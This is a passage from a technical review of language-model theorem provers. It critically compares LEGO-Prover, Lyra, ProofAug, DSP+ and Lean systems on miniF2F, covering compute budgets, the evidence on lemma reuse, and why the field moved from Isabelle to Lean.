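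The library grew to 22,532 lemmas. About 11% came from the prover, 38% from requests that the evolver proved, and 51% from variations. Isabelle verifies that each lemma is true, but not that it is useful. To show how the library grows, Wang and colleagues trace a family of lemmas from a 1988 IMO problem, which is to prove that (a² + b²)/(ab + 1) is a perfect square whenever it is a whole number. The first lemma assumes that a² + b² = k(ab + 1) and concludes that k = (a² + b²)/(ab + 1), which only restates the assumption without showing that k is a perfect square.

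With 100 attempts per problem, LEGO-Prover proved 50.0% of the test set from human informal proofs and 45.5% from proofs written by GPT-4. Both figures are the same in the October 2023 preprint and the ICLR 2024 version. The headline result of 57.0% on the validation set counts every problem proved in either setting, so it pools two runs of 100 attempts. The run with human proofs alone reached 55.3%. Wang and colleagues present the 57.0% as an advance on the 48.0% from subgoal-based learning, which was also cumulative.

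Wang and colleagues tested the library's contribution by removing it together with the evolver. The preprint, *LEGO-Prover* (2023), reports a validation pass rate at 50 attempts of 50.4% with the library and 47.1% without it, a difference of eight problems. The published version extends the test to 100 attempts and reports 55.3% and 50.4%, a difference of 12 problems. Wang and colleagues interpret the widening gap as a sign that the library becomes more useful as it grows. But removing the evolver also removed most of the system's extra calls to ChatGPT, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of stored lemmas from that of more computing. Even without the library, LEGO-Prover proved more validation problems than subgoal-based learning.

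### Whether LEGO-Prover reuses its lemmas

Wang and colleagues examined the 135 validation problems that LEGO-Prover had proved from human informal proofs, and judged that retrieved lemmas had helped with 24% of them. ChatGPT copied the lemma into the proof in roughly half of these cases and used it as a model for a new lemma in the rest.

Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024), in *Library Learning Doesn't*, searched the logs that Wang and colleagues had released for lemmas that appeared in the proofs of at least two problems. Across all four runs, covering both splits and both kinds of informal proof, the prompts for the successful attempts contained 1,233 lemmas. Only one appeared word for word in two proofs, and none appeared in three. A looser search for the lemmas' names found six that appeared in two proofs.

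These findings are compatible, because a lemma can help with one problem and never be used again. In the run that Wang and colleagues examined by hand, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues found no lemma copied into two proofs and only one name that appeared twice. A possible reason is that, by Wang and colleagues' own count, 71% of the lemmas that ChatGPT copied directly came from requests, which the prover writes for a particular problem. The evolver may therefore mostly be proving a missing step for a problem that the prover later tries again, which is a reasonable way to prove theorems but does not require a library shared between problems.

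Wang and colleagues also argue that lemmas which cannot be reused directly still help as examples, because Isabelle has checked every step. They illustrate this with the product of (4k + 4)/(4k) for k from 1 to 501, which equals 502. LEGO-Prover retrieved a lemma about a different product, 4 · 8 · … · 4n = 4ⁿ · n!, with a proof by induction. ChatGPT followed the same pattern to prove a general formula for products of fractions like those in the problem. However, the final proof establishes most of its steps, including the one that cites the new formula, with `eval`, which computes both sides. Isabelle could probably have computed the whole product without any lemma.

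In *LLM Library Learning Fails* (2025), Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si tested this indirect kind of reuse by running LEGO-Prover with newer OpenAI models. They measured how much of a lemma's text reappears in a proof in the same order, ignoring anything added in between. Retrieved lemmas often scored highly in one proof, which shows the model was using them. But they were no more likely to score highly in two proofs than lemmas the model had never been shown. One heavily used lemma gives a formula for the product of the terms 2^(2^k) + 3^(2^k). It generalizes a single AMC problem and is unlikely to help with any other.

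This measure would miss a lemma that the model had thoroughly paraphrased. A follow-up, *Is This LLM Library Learning?* (Berlot-Attwell, Sesterhenn and colleagues, 2026), therefore also compared the meanings of lemmas and proofs, using text embeddings. A typical lemma was close to one proof and much further from the next closest. The original logs showed the same pattern.

Berlot-Attwell and colleagues also compared LEGO-Prover with DSP at equal cost. With GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, a LEGO-Prover attempt cost about six times as much as a DSP attempt. With the reasoning model o3-mini, it cost 14 times as much. The table combines results from the 2025 and 2026 papers. Some models were run on only part of the test set because of the expense.

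| Model and share of test set | DSP | LEGO-Prover, same attempts | LEGO-Prover, similar cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, 100% | 35.9% | 25.8% | 17.5% |
| GPT-4o, 20% | 23.1% | 29.3% | 23.8% |
| o3-mini, 10% | 19.4% | 27.8% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3-14B, 10% | 20.8% | 30.6% | 15.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 100% | 8.2% | 29.0% | 15.7% |

The last column is somewhat unfair to LEGO-Prover, because cutting its attempts leaves the library little time to grow. The researchers therefore also gave DSP enough extra attempts to match LEGO-Prover's full budget, though they could not afford to match it fully for o3-mini. DSP generally did as well as LEGO-Prover or better, except with Llama 3.1, a small open model from Meta, where the extra attempts closed over half of the gap but not all.

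To test whether lemma reuse explained the remainder, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues ran LEGO-Prover with Llama 3.1 again but stopped problems from sharing lemmas. It proved 30.9% of the test set, compared with 29.0% with sharing, and the difference was within the variation between runs. This is the most direct evidence against the library, since the two versions used similar amounts of computation and differed only in lemma sharing. Some other part of LEGO-Prover must have helped Llama, and they suspect that the model is better at refining existing code than at writing a proof in one go.

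None of these experiments repeats the original exactly, because OpenAI had withdrawn the versions of GPT-3.5 that Wang and colleagues used. LEGO-Prover's 25.8% with GPT-4o-mini is also far below the original 50.0%, and rewording the prompts did not explain the difference. It is therefore unknown how the original system would have compared with DSP at equal cost, but the near absence of direct reuse was found in the original logs.

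### Comparing Lyra and LEGO-Prover

Lyra's 51.2% looks slightly better than LEGO-Prover's 50.0%, but Lyra made 200 attempts per problem and LEGO-Prover made 100. With equal attempts, LEGO-Prover is ahead when both start from human proofs:

| 100 attempts per problem | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Lyra, human proofs | 52.0% | 47.1% |
| LEGO-Prover, human proofs | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Lyra, GPT-4 drafts | 52.8% | 44.2% |
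| LEGO-Prover, GPT-4 drafts | 52.0% | 45.5% |

LEGO-Prover's lead over Lyra on the test set is seven problems with human proofs and three with GPT-4 drafts, so it could be luck. LEGO-Prover wrote its formal proofs with GPT-3.5, a weaker model than the GPT-4 that Lyra used. But each LEGO-Prover attempt includes two model calls and a share of the evolver's work, so equal attempts do not mean equal computing. The problem statements may also differ slightly. LEGO-Prover used the updated file from the DSP code release, while Lyra cites only the original benchmark. Lyra's human informal proofs probably came from the same updated file, but the paper does not confirm this.

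Lyra and LEGO-Prover benefited more from human proofs than DSP had. DSP proved only one more test problem from human proofs than from Minerva's drafts, but the difference was 7 for Lyra at 100 attempts and 11 for LEGO-Prover. LEGO-Prover's difference is unlikely to be luck, because the run with GPT-4 drafts proved no problem that the run with human proofs had missed. Combining the two test runs still gives 50.0%.

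## Later Isabelle systems and the move to Lean, 2024 to 2026

At the start of 2024, the strongest miniF2F results came from Isabelle provers. Lyra had proved 51.2% of the test set, while HyperTree Proof Search, a leading system for the proof assistant Lean, had proved 41.0%. By the middle of 2025, most of the field had stopped building Isabelle provers. The best Isabelle result had risen to 61.9%, but a Lean system had reached 88.9% on the same uncorrected problems.

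### Isabelle provers after LEGO-Prover

A step-by-step search like Thor's can spend its whole time limit on the details of an intermediate claim that turns out to be useless. Wang, Xin and colleagues (2024), in *Proving Theorems Recursively*, designed POETRY to avoid this by proving a theorem one level at a time. When the model states an intermediate claim, it adds `sorry`, so Isabelle accepts the claim without proof for now and the search continues with the outer proof. Once this outline is complete, POETRY searches for a proof of each skipped claim, and those proofs may skip claims of their own. If it cannot prove one of them, it returns to the level above and looks for a different outline. Such failures are expected because an outline can rest on a false claim. For example, a + b = b + a follows easily from the claim that a = b.

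POETRY uses a model with 1.3 billion parameters and does not call Sledgehammer. With one search per problem, it proved 42.2% of the test set. The same kind of model searching step by step proved 37.3%, or 12 fewer problems. This baseline used beam search, which always proposes distinct next steps. With random sampling, which often proposes the same step twice, it proved only 31.5%, so the less prominent change to beam search mattered slightly more than working level by level. Working level by level most clearly affected proof length. POETRY found miniF2F proofs of up to 18 steps, compared with three for the baseline, although its average was still only 2.1.

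Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024) returned to subgoals in *SubgoalXL*, this time training models on them. They started from Llama 3 8B and trained separate versions to translate problems into Isabelle, break them into subgoals and write the proofs. The versions help select each other's training data. For instance, a formal proof scores well if another model can easily reconstruct the subgoals from it. Three rounds of this, plus the initial data, produced about 38,000 verified proofs.

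SubgoalXL proved 56.1% of the test set, 12 problems more than Lyra, but it used 16,384 attempts per problem and Lyra used 200. With 64 attempts, it proved 39.3%. Each of its 16 trained models made 512 attempts per problem with a human informal proof and 512 without. The human proofs made almost no difference, with pass rates of 52.1% with them and 52.5% without. The pass rate rose from 51.2% with the initial models to 56.1% after the third round of training, but the total is cumulative and each round added thousands of attempts, so the benefit of repeated training is harder to judge.

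ProofAug, by Liu and colleagues, can save proof attempts that DSP would abandon because of one unfilled gap. It asks the model for a complete proof, runs it in Isabelle and replaces the parts that fail with gaps, which the automated prover then tries to fill. If the prover can't fill a gap, ProofAug deletes the surrounding block and has the prover try to prove the claim that the block was supposed to establish. It repeats this with larger blocks, if necessary until only the theorem statement is left.

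This helps when a model's argument is more complicated than the theorem requires. For example, an informal proof that the greatest common divisor of 180 and 168 is 12 might argue that any common divisor must also divide the difference of the two numbers. A formal version of this argument failed because it did not specify the type of the numbers, although `eval` proves the theorem in one step.

| Queries per problem | DSP, same model | ProofAug | Extra problems proved |
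|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.7% | 36.5% | 19 |
| 10 | 40.6% | 44.7% | 10 |
| 100 | 49.2% | 52.5% | 8 |

ProofAug's advantage shrinks as the query budget grows, probably because a fresh attempt often avoids the mistake that ProofAug would have repaired. An optional extension prompts the model for a new proof of a claim when the prover fails on it. At 500 queries, this raised the pass rate from 54.5% to 56.1%, a gain of four problems.

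ProofAug's best totals are 61.9% on the original statements and 66.0% on the corrected ones. The 66.0% took up to 2,100 queries per problem. For the 61.9%, Liu and colleagues give the budget as about 1,400 queries in one place and 1,700 in another. Both totals combine results from several prompts and settings that the researchers tried on the test set while looking for the best method, so they overstate how well a method fixed in advance would do.

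### Minilang, a proof language for models

In *IsaMini*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) investigated whether Isar itself limited language models' performance. Isar words such as `this`, `then` and `hence` refer to earlier facts without naming them, and some near-synonyms have different effects. The commands `moreover` and `ultimately` collect facts for a later step, while `also` and `finally` chain them, for example by deriving a ≤ c from a ≤ b and b ≤ c.

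Their alternative, Minilang, has 16 commands, compared with more than 29 in Isar, and it refers to facts by name. To finish a claim, the model writes `END`, which calls an improved Sledgehammer that first simplifies the goal and runs another of Isabelle's proof methods in parallel. The model can suggest facts to use or avoid, but Sledgehammer treats these only as hints, so an invented name does no harm.

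Since nobody had written proofs in Minilang, Xu and colleagues built a translator that converted about 85% of the proofs in the Archive of Formal Proofs. They then fine-tuned two models with 7 billion parameters on each language and tested them on PISA. The results for one of these, a base model from the DeepSeek-Prover project, separate the effect of the language from that of the hammer:

| PISA pass rate | 1 attempt | 8 attempts |
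|---|---|---|
| Isar | 40.2% | 50.5% |
| Minilang without the hammer | 35.5% | 44.9% |
| Isar with the improved hammer | 63.9% | 74.3% |
| Minilang with the improved hammer | 69.1% | 79.2% |

With one attempt, adding the hammer to Isar raised the success rate by 23.7 points, and switching from Isar to Minilang raised it by another 5.2. Without the hammer, Minilang did worse than Isar. Minilang's tactics act on only one subgoal at a time, and in 37.4% of the failures the model stopped while some subgoals were still unproved. The DeepSeek model had probably seen the PISA proofs in training. Llemma, the other model, did almost as well, with 68.0% and 78.9% in Minilang, although its developers had removed those proofs from its training data.

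### Lean overtakes Isabelle on miniF2F

Lean has a large mathematical library, Mathlib, and a proof language that mixes tactics with stated intermediate claims. HyperTree Proof Search reached its 41.0% in 2022 with a budget of 64 searches of 5,000 steps each. Its model had also trained on the miniF2F validation problems, as *Proving Theorems Recursively* notes.

DeepSeek-Prover, released in May 2024 by the Chinese company DeepSeek, was trained on 712,000 synthetic theorems, produced by using a language model to translate informal problems into Lean. It proved 50.0% of miniF2F problems with 65,536 attempts per problem. Its successor, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, reached 63.5% later that year with 32 searches of 6,400 attempts each.

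The leading systems of 2025 added large-scale reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce more of the outputs that earn a reward, in this case proofs that Lean accepts. The table gives the best results on the test set and their budgets. The 2025 figures for Lean come from a comparison in *Reviving DSP for Advanced Theorem Proving in the Era of Reasoning Models* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2025), and the 2026 figures come from *REAP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026).

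| System | Proof assistant | Budget per problem | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyperTree Proof Search (2022) | Lean | 64 searches × 5,000 | 41.0% |
| POETRY (2024) | Isabelle | 1 search | 42.2% |
| DeepSeek-Prover (2024) | Lean | 65,536 attempts | 50.0% |
| SubgoalXL (2024) | Isabelle | 16,384 attempts | 56.1% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 (2024) | Lean | 32 searches × 6,400 | 63.5% |
| ProofAug (2025) | Isabelle | about 1,400 queries | 61.9% |
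| Kimina-Prover Preview, 72B (2025) | Lean | 8,192 attempts | 80.7% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, 671B (2025) | Lean | 8,192 attempts | 88.9% |
| Reaper-1, 1.7B (2026) | Lean | 32 searches × 8,192 | 79.9% |
| Pythagoras-Prover, 4B (2026) | Lean | 32 attempts | 86.1% |

Lean's lead in 2025 was not due to larger budgets. With one attempt, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proved 61.9% of the problems, as many as ProofAug proved with all its prompts combined. With 32 attempts it proved 82.4%, a result the far smaller Pythagoras-Prover has since beaten. The two 2026 systems in the table are small models, so their results are probably not the best of the year.

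### DSP in Lean

Early Lean versions of DSP performed poorly. Cao and colleagues cite two that proved at most 28% and 31% of miniF2F, despite using newer models than the original's Codex. They attribute the low scores to Aesop, Lean's general search tactic, which is weaker than Sledgehammer.

In June 2025, Cao and colleagues revived Draft-Sketch-Prove as DSP+. A reasoning model, which works at length before answering, writes the draft. DSP+ discards the reasoning and keeps a short list of equations. A second model turns these into a Lean sketch and notes which hypotheses each claim should need. If Lean rejects a line, DSP+ removes it or replaces it with a gap, so one syntax error does not make the whole sketch unusable. Aesop then searches for proofs to fill the gaps, using standard Lean tactics and suggestions from BFS-Prover, a 7-billion-parameter model that proposes one proof step at a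 time.

DSP+ proved 52.5% of the test set with one attempt, 74.2% with 128 and 79.5% with 1,024. A stronger drafting model raised the 1,024-attempt result to 80.7%, matching Kimina-Prover's best result with an eighth of the attempts and about a fifth of the generated text. Cao and colleagues emphasise that they trained nothing themselves, but BFS-Prover's developers had trained it extensively on Lean proofs. It could already prove 70.8% of the test set on its own with a very large search budget.

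The ablations show that DSP+ depends heavily on BFS-Prover. When Aesop had only the standard tactics, the pass rate at 128 attempts fell from 74.2% to 47.5%, a loss of 65 problems. That is slightly below the 49.2% that Liu and colleagues obtained from ordinary DSP in Isabelle with 100 attempts and a much weaker model, although their model had human informal proofs to follow. DSP+ therefore still needed a strong prover to fill the gaps, but a trained model could replace Isabelle's Sledgehammer in that role. Removing the draft had a relatively small effect, and human informal proofs gave no overall benefit.

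Sketches also helped Cao and colleagues find eight wrongly formalised problems in the Lean test set. In one, the prover has to show that if log₂(log₁₆ n) = log₄(log₄ n), then the digits of n add up to 13. The intended solution is n = 256. But Lean defines the logarithm of 0 as 0, so n = 1 also satisfies the equation and the theorem is false. DSP+ proved ten of the twelve claims in its sketch, and the other two led the researchers to the error.

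### Why researchers moved

Xu and colleagues counted only eight Isabelle-based systems among 58 recent papers, though elsewhere they say they surveyed 46. They also provide the most direct evidence of why researchers moved to Lean, from conversations with leading members of the Isabelle community and with researchers from the DeepSeek-Prover papers who had previously worked on Isabelle. The main complaints were that Isabelle had no software for running many machine-learning sessions at once, and that Isar was hard for models to learn. Xu and colleagues report these complaints second-hand, and they were offering a solution to both problems.

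The complaint about software is plausible, because training by trial and error requires checking huge numbers of proofs. Zhao and colleagues used 2,048 processors to check SubgoalXL's proofs. But neither account compares Lean's speed with Isabelle's. Lean also has delays, and DSP+ saved about ten seconds per check by not reloading Mathlib each time.

The evidence on how much Isar's syntax hinders provers is mixed. Syntax errors made up 76% of the errors that Zhao and colleagues listed for SubgoalXL. But in experiments with Minilang, a new language, fewer syntax errors accounted for only about one of the five points gained. Syntax errors may therefore spoil many proof attempts without preventing many theorems from being proved.

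Several LEGO-Prover researchers later worked on Lean provers. Huajian Xin became the first author of DeepSeek-Prover, working with Xiaodan Liang, also from LEGO-Prover, and Wenda Li, who had worked on Thor and DSP. Xin, Liang and Li also worked on POETRY, which came out in the same month as DeepSeek-Prover. Two other LEGO-Prover researchers, Haiming Wang and Zhengying Liu, later worked on Kimina-Prover. The reasons these experienced Isabelle researchers chose Lean are not clear from the author lists.

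AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's Lean prover, is an unlikely cause of the initial move because its best-known result came in July 2024, two months after DeepSeek-Prover. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that AlphaProof handled the non-geometry problems at that year's IMO and AlphaGeometry 2 the geometry. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, equivalent to a silver medal, after experts had translated the problems. AlphaProof did influence later work, and Reaper-1's developers name it as their main inspiration.

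Library size cannot explain the move either. Xu and colleagues put Isabelle's standard library and Archive at about 5.4 million lines, compared with 1.2 million for Mathlib. Content may have mattered more than size, since Lean's material is almost entirely mathematical, as are most of the benchmarks. Lean's active community of mathematicians could also have attracted AI researchers, but this is conjecture.

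Lean gained a clear advantage once large collections of automatically formalised problems existed. SubgoalXL, an Isabelle system, had 38,000 synthetic proofs to train on, while DeepSeek-Prover had 712,000 synthetic theorems in Lean. Public collections have also made it easier to start a new Lean project, and Reaper-1's developers trained on several of them. But automatic formalisation does not require Lean, and researchers had translated competition problems into Isabelle as early as 2022. The collections therefore better explain why researchers stayed with Lean than why they first chose it.

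Reinforcement learning probably had a similar effect. DeepSeek-Prover-V2's success and the DSP+ ablation both show that a trained model can make up for the lack of a hammer, which removed one of the main reasons to prefer Isabelle. Automation still mattered, however. As Reaper-1 trained, it used fewer steps per proof but did more in each, including more calls to Lean's solvers.

Shared benchmarks favour proof assistants that are already popular. Wang, Ren and colleagues could test Reaper-1 on five Lean benchmarks and compare it with many earlier systems, but fewer recent results are available for comparison with an Isabelle prover. Liu and colleagues suggest that errors in the Isabelle version of miniF2F also contributed to Isabelle's lower scores. But their corrections and extra queries together raised ProofAug's total by just 4.1 points, so errors can explain only a small part of the gap.

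### The case for Isabelle

Isabelle's automation still makes weak models much more effective. The closest thing to a same-model comparison uses DeepSeekMath, the base model for both DeepSeek-Prover and ProofAug. DeepSeek-Prover trained it further on synthetic theorems and proved 50.0% of the test set in Lean with 65,536 attempts. ProofAug used it without further training and proved 52.5% in Isabelle with 100 queries. The comparison is not controlled, because the training differed, ProofAug's prompts included informal proofs, and each of its queries could trigger many calls to Sledgehammer.

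Lean is acquiring similar tools. Xu and colleagues cite two from May 2025: Lean-auto, which connects Lean to external automated provers, and Lean-SMT, which does the same for SMT solvers. At that time they considered Lean's hammers not yet ready or stable. Some Lean provers have since adopted premise selection. Reaper-1, for example, uses a separately trained model to find relevant facts in Mathlib. Jiang and colleagues warn against ranking proof assistants by degree of automation, because the result depends on the libraries, external tools and computing time available.

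Isabelle's readable proofs are less of an advantage than they were. Lean also allows a declarative style, and the DSP+ sketches were clear enough that researchers could use them to trace errors in the problem statements.

The strongest argument for Isabelle is that engineers have used it to verify software, including the seL4 operating-system kernel. Of the 46 papers that Xu and colleagues classified, 30 dealt only with competition mathematics and nine with computer-science applications such as verifying programs. Lean's lead on miniF2F is therefore weak evidence of which proof assistant would be better for AI-assisted verification. Work on AI provers for Isabelle also continued into January 2026, when *Vibe Coding an LLM-powered Theorem Prover* appeared.
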